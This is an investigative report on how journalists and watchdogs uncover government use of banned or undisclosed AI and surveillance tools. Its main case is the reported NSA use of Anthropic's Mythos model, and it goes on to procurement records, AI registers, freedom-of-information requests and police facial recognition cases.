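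Nobody confirmed Axios's report at the time. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not respond. *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, a Reuters story carried by the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, stated that Reuters could not immediately verify the claim. Reuters could establish only that Axios had published it and that the NSA was part of the Defense Department.

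Earlier reports had made the story less surprising than its headline suggested. In March, sources had told CBS News that the military was using Claude in the war on Iran. Days before the story ran, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* quoted an administration official as saying that "All the intel agencies use Anthropic". The story's two sources added the name of an agency under the Pentagon's authority and the name of a model that was not public when the ban began.

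In June, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the agency. Ferreira (2026) covered the story in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. The Financial Times report also relied on two unnamed people, according to TechNews' *英媒：Anthropic 告五角大廈卻替美國安局部署網攻 AI* (2026).

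The closest thing to confirmation came from Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. At a hearing that month, Warner said the NSA's chief, Joshua Rudd, had reported that the model needed only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems". The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026) also cited an unnamed official who qualified this claim, saying that the model had found some vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. Warner's remark is second-hand and concerns a joint testing exercise. It supports the claim that intelligence agencies worked with Mythos but does not establish what the NSA was doing with the model in April.

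Later that month, parts of the NSA lost access to a newer version, Mythos 5. In *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, DiMolfetta (2026) linked the loss to White House restrictions, not to any finding that the agency had broken the Pentagon's rules.

### Whether the NSA broke a rule

On the day of the scoop, five measures bore on the NSA's use of the model.

| Measure | What it meant for the NSA | Status on 19 April 2026 |
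|---|---|---|
| President Trump's order, 27 February | Phase out Anthropic's technology within six months | The California court had blocked it |
| Hegseth's order, 27 February | Accept Anthropic's services for at most six more months | The California court had blocked it |
| Section 3252 designation, March | Buy nothing from Anthropic for national security systems | The California court had blocked it |
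| Section 4713 designation, March | Keep Anthropic out of the procurements it covers | In force |
| Davies's second memo, 2 April | Remove Anthropic's products by 29 September | In force, with more than five months to run |

Taken literally, the memo did not yet forbid anything the NSA was reported to be doing, since an agency that must remove a product by September may still have it in April. Even without the injunction, the phase-out periods in the two February orders would still have been running.

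The argument that the NSA broke the rules anyway depends on the model being new. A phase-out is meant to let an agency wind down systems it already relies on, and *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) described this one as covering technology "already embedded in military platforms". Anthropic announced Mythos five weeks after the ban. An agency that adopts a new product from a banned supplier is not transitioning away from that supplier, regardless of the deadline.

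If the NSA broke a rule, it was more likely the section 4713 designation, because that restricted procurement immediately. But it is unclear whether the NSA procured anything. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had committed resources "at no cost to national security customers" to help secure critical software. If the NSA's access was part of that effort, it may not have involved a purchase, much as police officers used free trials of Clearview without a contract. Davies could also have granted an exemption.

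The reported use probably did not breach the removal memo, and it is unclear whether it breached the procurement rule. It did contradict the Pentagon's public position that the company was too dangerous to deal with. An outsider would need the access agreement and any exemption to decide whether the use was unlawful. The two sources described the use but provided neither document.

### What the courts made of it

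The report was more useful as evidence about the government's motives. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it due process. Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) quoted her view that national security was "not a blank check" for retaliation against critics. She thought some facts were hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, including news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying Mythos. The government offered no evidence to explain why it would want to work with a company it considered so dangerous.

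An anonymous disclosure thus helped undermine the ban, though nobody had used the disclosure to enforce it. The judge cited the reports as news and did not verify them independently. The government's failure to answer them made them more persuasive but did not amount to an admission.

The Washington appeals court reached the opposite result on 25 September. It voted two to one to uphold the section 4713 designation, so the Pentagon could continue removing Claude and barring contractors from using Anthropic's products in department work. The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that a supplier could be a risk under this law even without a bad motive. The ruling does not bar the company from the government as a whole, according to an Associated Press story published by CP24, *U.S. Federal court says Pentagon can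 label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

The part of the ban that mattered most for the NSA therefore survived. The removal deadline fell four days after the ruling, on 29 September. Unless the Pentagon moved the deadline again or granted an exemption, any NSA use of Anthropic's products after that date would be a much clearer breach than the one Axios reported.

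### How much an unnamed source is worth

The two sources agreed only on the central claim. Axios attributed the statement that Mythos was spreading more widely within the department to just one of them, while Reuters attributed it to "sources". This small change would make readers of the Reuters story think the claim had twice the support.

Axios did not say where its sources worked. They could have been NSA staff, officials elsewhere or people close to Anthropic. The administration was divided, and some officials wanted to end the dispute so they could use Anthropic's tools. Anyone on that side had an obvious reason to make the NSA's use public. That possible motive is a reason to want a second source from the other side of the dispute, though it does not make the claim false.

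Leaked documents are easier to check. A senior Pentagon official confirmed that the memo CBS News obtained was authentic. Breaking Defense matched the September deadline in the second memo against an official website for reporting compliance. No one had reported that deadline before July, so the press needed inside sources even to learn exactly what the restriction was.

### Retaliation and secrecy

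If only a dozen people know about a new tool, a detailed story may let the agency identify an anonymous source. This gives reporters a reason to leave out the details that would let others check the story.

Trying official channels first does not guarantee safety either. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, took concerns about a surveillance programme to superiors, congressional staff and Defense Department investigators, and later spoke to a reporter. The Justice Department charged him with ten felonies in 2010. The case collapsed the next year and he pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour, but by then he had lost his career.

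Suppliers can also face penalties for asking questions. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, justified the designation of Anthropic by writing that its leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations. He later explained that he was referring to a comment an unnamed executive had made to another software company. The record did not show what the concern was, and Anthropic had told the Pentagon that it did not object to the use. Thirty-eight people working in AI warned the court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Lin's ruling gives suppliers some protection when they speak publicly, but it may not reassure an engineer who has noticed something odd in a customer's account.

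Agencies have a serious case for keeping some of this secret. An adversary that knows which model the NSA uses can study the same model for weaknesses. If it becomes public that a model broke into classified systems, attackers also learn that those systems have weaknesses worth finding. Disclosure to the intelligence committees avoids most of this danger while still letting someone outside the agency object, and Rudd's briefing of Warner suggests that at least some information about Mythos was disclosed this way.

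The case for secrecy is weaker when the government publicly relies on the restriction. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that government lawyers defended the designation before the Washington appeals court in May while officials were working out how to adopt Mythos. The judges needed to know whether the Pentagon's own agencies were using the supplier it called a risk, and the government could have told them under seal without revealing to an adversary how the NSA used the model.

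## Purchasing records and official registers of AI use

Outsiders can sometimes discover that an agency uses a restricted tool without a source inside it, because governments publish records. Many put their purchases online so that companies can compete for contracts and taxpayers can see where the money goes. Some also keep a register, an official list on which agencies must declare the AI or surveillance tools they use. Searching these records is legal and doesn't require anyone to risk their job. But officials write the entries, and an agency that wants to hide a tool can often leave it out.

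### How a purchase becomes visible

In the United States, the earliest public sign of a large purchase may be a forecast, in which an agency tells companies what it expects to buy. *DHS sunsets its Acquisition Planning Forecast System* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that planning documents gave the first public evidence that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) wanted robot dogs and gloves that deliver electric shocks.

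The agency then issues a tender, which describes what it needs and invites companies to bid. Federal agencies must generally advertise contracts worth more than $25,000 on SAM.gov, a government website. If an agency wants one particular product, it usually has to post a justification explaining why no other would do. This justification can be the most useful document for an investigator, because it names the product and may describe how staff will use it.

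The contract award gives the winner and the price. Basic facts about the award also go into public databases such as USAspending.gov. Staff then send purchase orders under the contract, and the supplier sends invoices. Orders and invoices can list individual licences, but agencies seldom publish them, so outsiders usually have to request them. In England, councils must publish every payment above £500, but not the invoice for it.

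Public databases of federal contracts normally show Defense Department data after a 90-day delay, and they omit classified contracts. If the NSA did buy access to Mythos, a search of these databases would probably not have shown it.

Purchasing records also move between websites. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, announced that it would close its forecast site on 30 October 2026 and show no forecasts until a replacement page opened on 5 November. It did not explain the change when Wilkinson asked. The government's main contract database had already moved into SAM.gov. Such moves can break old links and saved searches, so investigators have good reason to keep copies of what they find.

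### Searching by vendor, reseller and product

Suppose a reporter suspects that an agency is using a banned face search product. She first searches the agency's purchasing records for the vendor's legal name, which may differ from its brand, and for its subsidiaries and former names. She then checks the vendor's website for resellers and searches for the agency's payments to each of them. Finally, she searches for product names and then for general phrases such as "biometric matching" or "image search", since an official may have described the purchase only as "software licences".

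The dates on a contract matter as much as the names. A contract signed before a ban may be harmless, but a renewal signed afterwards is not. An investigator also needs evidence of use, because a contract shows only that an agency paid for access to a tool, and the licences may never have been used.

Contract documents can reveal a whole programme. Kimery (2026) reported in *ICE contract reveals nationwide architecture behind HSI’s National Tracking Program* that a new contract in September 2026 disclosed unusually specific details of a little-known operation that manages ICE's location tracking across the country.

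It is harder to show from a contract that an agency broke a rule. DHS bars its staff from using AI for improper large-scale monitoring or tracking of individuals. ICE awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract for services that could monitor a million people and flag possible crimes before they happen, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). ICE said it would check any AI the company used against DHS policy.

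Under the version of that policy in force since September, however, the chief AI officer may waive any requirement, including a prohibition. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected that the officer need not notify Congress or the public. An outsider who finds a prohibited tool in purchasing records may therefore have no way of knowing whether the officer had waived the prohibition.

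### Purchases that the records miss

Small purchases often go unpublished. US agencies generally don't have to report purchases below the "micro-purchase" threshold, which rose from $10,000 to $15,000 in October 2025, and staff can make them with a government payment card. Fort Wayne paid $4,000 for its year of access to Clearview. At that price, a federal office could buy three years of access without creating an entry in the contract database. The price of software is a poor guide to how intrusive it is. Free trials like Clearview's fall below any reporting threshold.

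Resellers cause a different problem, because the payment appears under the reseller's name instead of the original supplier's. In December 2017 ICE bought access to a national database of licence-plate sightings from West Publishing, a Thomson Reuters company. The Verge reported the following month that the contract did not name the source of the data, which an ICE representative identified as Vigilant Solutions. A search of purchasing records for Vigilant would therefore have missed the award.

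Sometimes another agency pays for the tool, as when a New York fire marshal searched Clearview for the police under the Fire Department's contract. Federal agencies may soon provide such access on a much larger scale. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) describes a DHS document that outlines plans to give local police face recognition used by federal immigration agents. If officers in a city with a ban received such an app, the city's accounts would show no purchase.

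Private donors can also keep a tool out of public accounts. Police foundations are charities that raise money for a department. In 2007 the Los Angeles police wanted software from Palantir, a data analysis company, and the retailer Target gave the city's police foundation $200,000 to buy it, ProPublica reported in 2014.

In 2016, a company filmed Baltimore from a small plane for the city's police, without the public or the city council knowing. Two Texas philanthropists paid for the flights, so the arrangement never came before the city's spending board. Bloomberg Businessweek exposed the flights in August, about eight months after they began, and the police then confirmed them. No rule specifically banned the flights, and the plane carried cameras rather than an AI tool. A federal appeals court later ruled against a revived version of the programme.

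Even a department that pays from its own budget may withhold the details. Much of what is known about the New York police's surveillance spending, for example, became public through litigation.

The fastest-growing gap may be AI functions bundled into ordinary products. Kimery (2026) reports in *ICE contract reveals AI social media monitoring capabilities, raises surveillance questions* that ICE's contract for Hootsuite, which many companies use to manage their social media accounts, covers AI-powered monitoring and visual recognition. The contract gave these details, but a line in the accounts reading "social media software" would not have.

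Many British councils are buying AI cameras that can detect weapons, trespassing or faces, and each council chooses which functions to switch on. Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026) used freedom-of-information data to show that Preston had enabled facial recognition on 130 cameras and North Tyneside on 193. North Tyneside compared passing faces with a watchlist, and added people to it at the request of Northumbria Police. Preston said it used a watchlist on only one camera, in a council contact centre, to spot people banned from the town hall.

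No British statute specifically forbids councils from using live facial recognition, although data protection law limits how they do it, so this was undisclosed use more than forbidden use. Both councils confirmed the use, and neither had consulted the public. If North Tyneside switched on the face function when it announced its cameras in March 2026, about five months passed before the August article. The article prompted calls for regulation, but no regulator had acted by the time it was published.

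Bundling can also produce false alarms. Cambridgeshire, Blaby and Buckinghamshire councils told the website Comparitech that they used facial recognition, then told Liberty Investigates that they did not. Officials may have confused owning a camera that can recognise faces with using it to do so. A purchase record could not have shown which answer was correct, because a council buys the same camera whether or not it uses facial recognition.

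### The FBI and the phone-location tool

An intermediary may hide a supplier's identity even from the agency that pays. The best-documented case involves spyware, not AI, but an agency could buy an AI tool in the same way.

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department blacklisted NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company. Days later Riva Networks, a small government contractor in New Jersey, completed a deal for an NSO tool called Landmark. Landmark locates a phone from the base stations it connects to, typically to within 100 to 200 metres, according to 9to5Mac. The contract disguised Riva as "Cleopatra Holdings" and named the "United States government" as the ultimate user, without identifying an agency. Extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US government may already be violating its own executive order* show that the contract allowed the government to use the tool against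 targets in Mexico.

The New York Times, which had seen the contract, exposed the deal in April 2023, 17 months after it was signed. White House officials said they had known nothing about it and told the FBI to find out who the customer was. In July, *Who Paid for a Mysterious Spy Tool?* (Mazzetti, Bergman and Goldman, 2023) reported that the customer was the FBI itself. The bureau said it had used the tool unwittingly, and its director, Christopher Wray, ended the contract with Riva.

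This explanation is possible, since an agency that pays a contractor for phone locations may not ask how the contractor gets them. But the FBI had bought another NSO product through Riva two years earlier, so it had more reason than most customers to ask.

It is also unclear which rule the deal broke. Mazzetti and colleagues wrote that the blacklist effectively banned American companies from doing business with NSO, but it formally restricts exports to the company, not purchases from it. In March 2023, President Biden signed a clearer restriction, an order barring agencies from operational use of commercial spyware that threatens national security.

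No search of public spending databases could have exposed Landmark. These databases cover what an agency pays its contractor, not what the contractor pays a supplier such as NSO. A search for Riva might have turned up its government work, but an investigator would have needed the private contract to connect the company to NSO.

### When headquarters does not know

Agencies can declare only the tools they know about. Of the 14 agencies that GAO assessed in 2021, 13 could not say which outside facial recognition systems their staff were using. GAO did not assess whether the other six agencies that had reported owning or using the technology tracked such use.

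Some agencies thought tracking was someone else's job. The IRS's criminal investigators told GAO they did not track these systems because they did not own them, and the Postal Inspection Service said the owner was responsible for governing their use. ICE was the exception among the 14 agencies. It was drawing up a list of approved products and planned log-in sheets for supervisors to check.

By March 2026, 11 of the 13 agencies had introduced a way to track outside systems. GAO wanted agencies to know which systems staff used, not to count every search, but some went further. Postal inspectors, for example, must now record the system, the date, their own name and the case number each time. Other agencies were slower to act. The State Department's Bureau of Diplomatic Security did not issue its policy until August 2025.

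Six of the 13 agencies have also assessed the risks of these systems, three have not finished, and the other four told GAO they had no plans to use outside facial recognition. Two of those four, the IRS investigators and the Capitol Police, reported no such use since they began tracking it. Officers may have stopped once they had to ask permission, but tracking that relies on self-reporting would give the same result if a few had continued without reporting it.

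### Three registers

The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union each have a register that covers AI in government, but their rules differ considerably.

| Register | Who must declare | Main exemptions | Who checks | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal AI use case inventories | Federal agencies, at least once a year | The Defense Department, intelligence agencies, and classified or sensitive uses | The White House budget office collects the lists; GAO and inspectors general audit some of them | Operating, with late and incomplete entries |
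| UK algorithmic transparency records | Central government departments, and public bodies that deal directly with the public | National security, and details that a body could withhold under freedom-of-information law | The government's technology department reviews drafts | Compulsory by government policy, not by statute; voluntary for councils and police |
| EU database under the AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI, and public bodies that use it | Military, defence and national security uses; police and migration entries are not public | National supervisors, mainly data protection authorities for police uses | Lawmakers have backed a delay of the high-risk rules to December 2027 |

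An executive order first required US agencies to inventory their AI uses in 2020, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. GAO noted in a review of generative AI that the Defense Department is exempt. The NSA is part of that department, so nobody could have checked the reports about the NSA and Mythos against an inventory. DHS must list only "non-classified and non-sensitive" uses, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025). FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reported that the Justice Department's latest list includes 50 uses at the FBI, but that the department acknowledges withholding some information.

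Auditors have found many mistakes in these lists. In one government-wide review, GAO recommended that 15 agencies correct or complete their inventories. In another review, GAO found that DHS did not verify whether its entries were AI, and that one of its two cybersecurity entries was not. The Small Business Administration did not publish its first inventory until March 2026, and GAO (2026) reported that the agency's officials could not work out why it had published none before.

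Most of these checks start from the public inventory, so they are better at finding bad entries than missing ones. The DHS inspector general could also compare it with the department's internal inventory, and found 66 AI uses that DHS had left off the public one without formal justification, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Some may have been harmless office software, but outsiders could not tell.

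### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that ICE officers use to identify people in the street. An officer photographs a face, fingerprints or an identity document, and the app sends the image to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another part of DHS. CBP's systems compare it with government records and return possible names.

The press revealed ICE's facial recognition app seven months before DHS listed it in its AI inventory. ICE began using the app on 20 May 2025. On 26 June, 404 Media reported on it from a leaked email to all staff of ICE's deportation branch, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. DHS updated the inventory that July but left the app out. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) described the version published on 28 January 2026, which was the first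 to include the app. Officers had been using it for eight months by then.

The inventory still provided the start date needed to calculate the exposure lag. It was also the first official confirmation that the technology came from the company NEC, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. A search of ICE's contracts would not have found NEC because ICE gets the technology through CBP and has no contract of its own with the company, according to the entry in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*.

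No law banned the app, but its use was subject to conditions. DHS lists it as "high-impact", a category for AI whose output can be a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. White House rules gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to test such tools, assess their effects, monitor them and let people appeal, or stop using them. In January, ICE's entry listed all four safeguards as "in-progress".

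The latest entry, dated 12 June 2026, still lists the app as deployed and high-impact. ICE now answers the question about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights with "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established". EconoTimes noted that the entry does not include the monitoring results or a performance rate.

DHS posted its revised inventory in July, more than three months after the deadline, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The dates in the inventory don't show whether ICE completed the safeguards by 3 April or continued scanning faces without them.

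The same revision disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been operating since June 2025, although the January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed. ICE also moved a licence-plate tool from "deployed" back to "pilot" and deleted every field about its safeguards. Pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards if they stay small and short. CBP reclassified a travellers' identity app as lower-impact and deleted what it had written about the app's safeguards. A reader of only the new version would have missed these changes, so registers are worth comparing with their earlier versions.

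In February, GAO found that the January inventory contained the required information. In October, *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. GAO was checking whether officials had filled in the form, so an entry that reads "in-progress" eight months after deployment can pass and still leave the public unable to judge the tool.

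### The British and European registers

Each British record describes what a tool does, what data it uses and how staff oversee it. The government made the records compulsory for its departments in February 2024, but that November The Guardian reported that no department had registered a system since then. A batch of records appeared the following month, so official disclosure followed press coverage, as it had with Mobile Fortify.

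Preston and North Tyneside could leave their cameras off the register because councils don't have to take part. Departments that must take part only have to register tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about people. A department might argue that this excludes a face search because the search only produces leads, which an officer then checks. DHS has used similar reasoning. In January it listed 46 active uses that the rules presumed to be high-impact but that it had decided were not, mostly because they only supported human decisions.

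The EU database has stricter formal rules. Under the AI Act, a public body must register its use of a high-risk system and may not use one that its provider has not registered. Failing to register is therefore a breach, which an inspector could prove without showing that the tool harmed anyone.

For police, migration and border agencies, however, the entries go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. These agencies also don't have to file the summary of effects on fundamental rights that other public bodies must provide. A reporter who finds no entry for a police face search tool can't tell whether the police registered it, because theaentry would be hidden from her either way. A supervisor with access could spot a missing entry if they compared the section with purchasing records or a leaked client list.

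The Act's high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed a new date of 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing. That should in practice postpone registration too. Public bodies have until August 2030 to make older systems comply, so the database may remain a poor guide to existing tools for years.

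### Estimating how many users both lists miss

Even an incomplete register can help an investigator estimate hidden use if there is a second list to compare it with. Suppose 120 agencies have declared a tool on a register, and a leak from the vendor names 90 agencies, 30 of which are on the register. Together, the two lists contain 120 + 90 − 30 = 180 different agencies.

Ecologists use such overlaps to count fish. They mark and release one catch, then see how many fish in a second catch carry the mark. In this example a third of the agencies in the leak, 30 out of 90, are on the register. If the leak is a fair sample of all users, the register must also contain about a third of all users. It has 120, so the total is about 360:

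120 × 90 ÷ 30 = 360

Subtracting the 180 known agencies from the estimated total leaves about 180 that appear on neither list. Because only 30 agencies appear on both lists, chance alone could easily move the estimated total anywhere from about 270 to 440.

The calculation assumes that registered and unregistered agencies are equally likely to appear in the leak, which is doubtful for covert use. If officers sign up for free trials on their own, their agency won't register the tool, but the vendor will have their accounts. Unregistered agencies would then be more likely than registered ones to appear in the leak, and the estimate would be too high.

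The error can be large. The leak includes 30 of the 120 registered agencies, or 25%, and 60 unregistered agencies. If it also includes 25% of all unregistered users, there are 240 of them, which gives the total of 360. But if unregistered users are twice as likely to appear in the leak, the 60 are half of them, so there are only 120. The true total is then 240, and 60 agencies are missing from both the register and the leak instead of 180.

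The estimate can also be too low. An agency that stays off the register may also try to stay out of the vendor's files, for instance by buying through a contractor. If unregistered users are only half as likely as registered ones to appear in the leak, the 60 found there represent 480 agencies. The total rises to 600, of which 420 appear in neither the register nor the leak.

Spelling mistakes also raise the estimate. If ten agencies appear on both lists under different names and nobody notices, the true overlap is 40 and the estimate should be 270. Clearview's data contained misspelled names, and an investigator working with data like that would have to clean both lists before comparing them. The lists must also cover the same tool, the same period and the same kinds of agency. The estimate leaves out an intelligence service that is exempt from the register and buys under a cover name, because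 it has almost no chance of appearing on either list.

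## Freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits

Registers and spending databases hold only what officials have chosen to publish. A freedom-of-information (FOI) request is a legal demand for unpublished records, such as emails, text messages and invoices. It can uncover a use that never involved a purchase, such as a proxy search. But the suspected agency's own staff search for the records and can take years to release them.

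### Wording a request

Suppose a reporter suspects that detectives in a city that bans facial recognition are asking a neighbouring force to run photos through its system. If she asks for "all records about facial recognition", the agency may reject the request as too vague or send her only its policy. She will do better to specify a date range, the units whose email accounts should be searched, and search terms, including vendors' names, since an officer may write "Clearview" without mentioning facial recognition. She should also ask for all emails to and from the neighbouring force, with attachments.

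Austin's emails show how much the wording of a records request matters. In December 2022 a detective wrote to David Wilson, an officer in Leander, that the robbery unit "advised me you are able to do facial recognition", MacMillan reported. A search for "facial recognition" would find this email. But another Austin officer answered a set of photos with "That's him! Thank you very much", and a keyword search could miss that reply. A reporter who knows Wilson's name can request every message between him and the Austin police. She can also send the same request to Leander, in case Austin's staff search badly or have deleted their copies.

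Work messages on an officer's own phone may also be public records. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that they can be, though an agency may rely on its employees to search their own devices. FOI laws mostly don't cover private companies and charities, but a requester can still get their correspondence with the police from the police.

Usage logs are worth requesting by name, and requesters have obtained them from licence-plate networks and face recognition systems. Stanley (2026) recalls in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* that police in Tampa, Florida, scanned faces in a busy neighbourhood in 2001, and that the ACLU obtained the log of matches under the state's open records law. The system had not identified anyone in the police database, and the department then admitted that it had not used the software for months.

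### From refusal to release

A US federal agency has 20 working days to decide on a request, though it can extend the deadline and often misses it. If it refuses, the requester first appeals within the agency and can then sue. In court the agency has to justify what it withheld, usually with a list of the documents and the exemption it claims for each. The judge can read disputed documents in private and order their release. The judge can also review the agency's search, which has to be reasonable but doesn't have to find every document.

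In San Francisco, people can also take complaints about city records to the Sunshine Ordinance Task Force. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) did so after the press reported in September 2020 that a regional intelligence centre had run a face search on a picture from a San Francisco police bulletin. EFF had asked the police for 11 categories of records about the case and their dealings with the centre. The police took extra time, then released one document, a statement they had emailed to reporters. They withheld some records as investigative and said they could not find the others, including any agreement with the centre, although two of their officers worked there and the police chief chaired its executive board.

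The police found 20 more pages, including the bulletin itself, only after EFF complained. The complaint took a year and a half to reach a full hearing. The Task Force then ruled unanimously that the police had broken state and local law, and gave them five days to search again and answer each point. It also voted to refer the matter for an investigation of wilful failure to comply, but withdrew the referral because it was unclear which official to name.

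### What an agency may withhold

Every FOI law has exemptions, and several could readily cover records of covert AI use. An agency can usually withhold records whose release would harm an open investigation, so it could withhold a bulletin with a suspect's face until the case ends. It may also withhold records that reveal investigative techniques. Police could argue that criminals would avoid a street if they knew which cameras there recognise faces, but this is harder to argue about a product that the vendor advertises.

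Trade-secret exemptions may cover a vendor's manual, but they seldom justify hiding the whole contract. Privacy exemptions let officials black out names and faces, but the date of a search, the department and the name of the tool may be enough to prove that a ban was breached. Exemptions for legal advice and internal deliberation are more of an obstacle, because an official who thought a tool was illegal would probably have said so in a memo covered by them.

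Some agencies refuse requests because the work would take too long. A British police force, for example, can generally turn down a request if finding the information would take more than 18 hours.

### Neither confirm nor deny

An ordinary refusal can reveal that records exist. If the NSA answered a request about Mythos by saying that it had 40 classified documents, the requester would learn that the agency had some connection with the model. US agencies can therefore refuse to confirm or deny that records exist.

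Lawyers call an agency's refusal to say whether it has the requested records a Glomar response, after the Glomar Explorer, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. When the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked for records of the CIA's efforts to keep the story out of the press, the agency would not say whether it had any. In 1976 a federal appeals court accepted that an agency may answer this way if it can justify doing so.

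Refusing to say whether records exist conceals the answer only if the agency also refuses when it has no records. If it said "no records" whenever that was true, people would take a refusal to mean that records exist. An agency therefore gives the same reply whether it obeys a ban or breaks it.

Intelligence agencies can also withhold records under their own statutes. A 1959 law lets the NSA withhold information about its activities, and courts don't make the agency prove that disclosure would do harm. In 2010, after hackers attacked Google, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital rights group, asked the NSA for its communications with the company. The agency refused to confirm or deny that it had any, and the appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in 2012. A request about the NSA and Anthropic would very likely end the same way.

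An agency loses this protection for facts it has officially acknowledged. But courts generally don't count news reports or a senator's remarks as an agency's acknowledgement, so neither the Axios story about Mythos nor Warner's comments would help a requester much. In Britain, the Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover GCHQ at all.

Police forces have also refused to confirm or deny that they hold records. In 2018 New York's highest court allowed the city's police to give this reply about surveillance records on two Muslim men.

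### Amnesty International and the New York police

On 15 September 2020, the US branch of the human rights organisation Amnesty International asked the New York police for records on their surveillance of that year's Black Lives Matter protests. The police refused after four and a half months. Amnesty appealed four weeks later, and the police refused again 12 days after that. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York privacy group, sued on Amnesty's behalf on 15 July 2021. These dates come from S.T.O.P.'s *Amnesty International USA -against- New York City Police Department*.

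In court, the police argued that there were too many records to handle. Justice Laurence Love ruled in 2022 that Amnesty had "utterly refuted" this claim, according to *USA*, Amnesty International UK's press release on the decision. Love ordered the police to disclose 2,700 documents and emails from March to September 2020 about buying facial recognition and using it at the protests, but Amnesty first had to submit its request again.

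The two groups published their findings in November 2025, five years and two months after the request. More than half of that time passed after Amnesty had won in court, though the groups must have spent some of it reading the documents. Amnesty International's *USA*, the press release announcing the findings, mentions a "five-year long lawsuit", but the five years run from the request, and the suit was a little over four years old.

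Unlike Clearview's leaked account totals, the documents describe individual searches. On New Year's Eve 2019, police ran a face search on two men in Times Square after someone reported that they were not dancing and that one had shouted into a phone in a Middle Eastern language. The same night, officers ran face searches on people who had posted slang such as "NYE in Times Square is da BOMB". In April 2020, police identified two singers because of the content of their music video, and in June they identified a protester who had written that "cops should die".

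The department had spent more than $5 million on facial recognition in 2019 and 2020 and was spending at least $100,000 more each year. It had stopped tracking the technology's accuracy in 2015, after finding the error rate too high.

Amnesty wants a ban on police facial recognition, and it chose these examples from a much larger set. Some are debatable. A detective might say that a post about killing police officers deserved a closer look, and another search concerned graffiti, which is a crime whatever its message. The case of a "controversial protestor on twitter" is harder to defend, because officers acknowledged there was no threat but decided to keep monitoring the person's accounts.

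New York City had not banned police use of facial recognition. The relevant restriction was the department's own policy, and the police did not issue a formal one until March 2020, after the New Year's Eve searches. The groups report one breach, in which officers worked with the US Marshals Service to obtain the services of a controversial facial recognition company and used them to monitor a private Instagram account.

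The earliest of these searches stayed out of public view for almost six years. The police department's own files confirm the searches, so no official had to admit anything. The groups used the findings to press for two city council measures, already sponsored by a majority of members, to restrict the technology. The press release mentions no disciplinary action.

### Proxy searches in Austin and San Francisco

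Reports of the Austin case disagree about how many of the 13 searches officers requested. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others...* counts 13 requests, but MacMillan found clear requests for only six. An officer who receives a match without asking for it has a better excuse. The distinction matters less for the city, because its resolution also covers "information obtained" from the technology.

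The story doesn't separate what public records requests produced from what anonymous sources provided, so readers can't tell how much the requests alone would have uncovered. The requests had a good chance of uncovering something because Wilson pasted search results into ordinary emails.

At least one person the searches identified, Tyrell Johnson, was awaiting trial for armed robbery when the story appeared. Johnson said he was innocent and asked why the police didn't have to follow the law too. Prosecutors said they had other evidence, including a matching hand tattoo. The city said that it had not known about the practice and that investigations were under way.

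The San Francisco figures came from the police department's annual surveillance report. In it, the department told the Board of Supervisors in 2023 that its officers had requested five face searches from outside agencies in 2020 and 2021. Two officers had asked a fusion centre, an office where police agencies pool intelligence, and one of them had also asked police in neighbouring Daly City. No search returned a match. Secure Justice, a group that monitors police surveillance, gave the report to The Washington Post.

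Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reports that the police admitted six violations and blamed most of them on two officers. The annual report includes five searches, all by two officers. Both counts could be right if somebody else made a sixth search, but five is the safer number because the annual report describes the cases.

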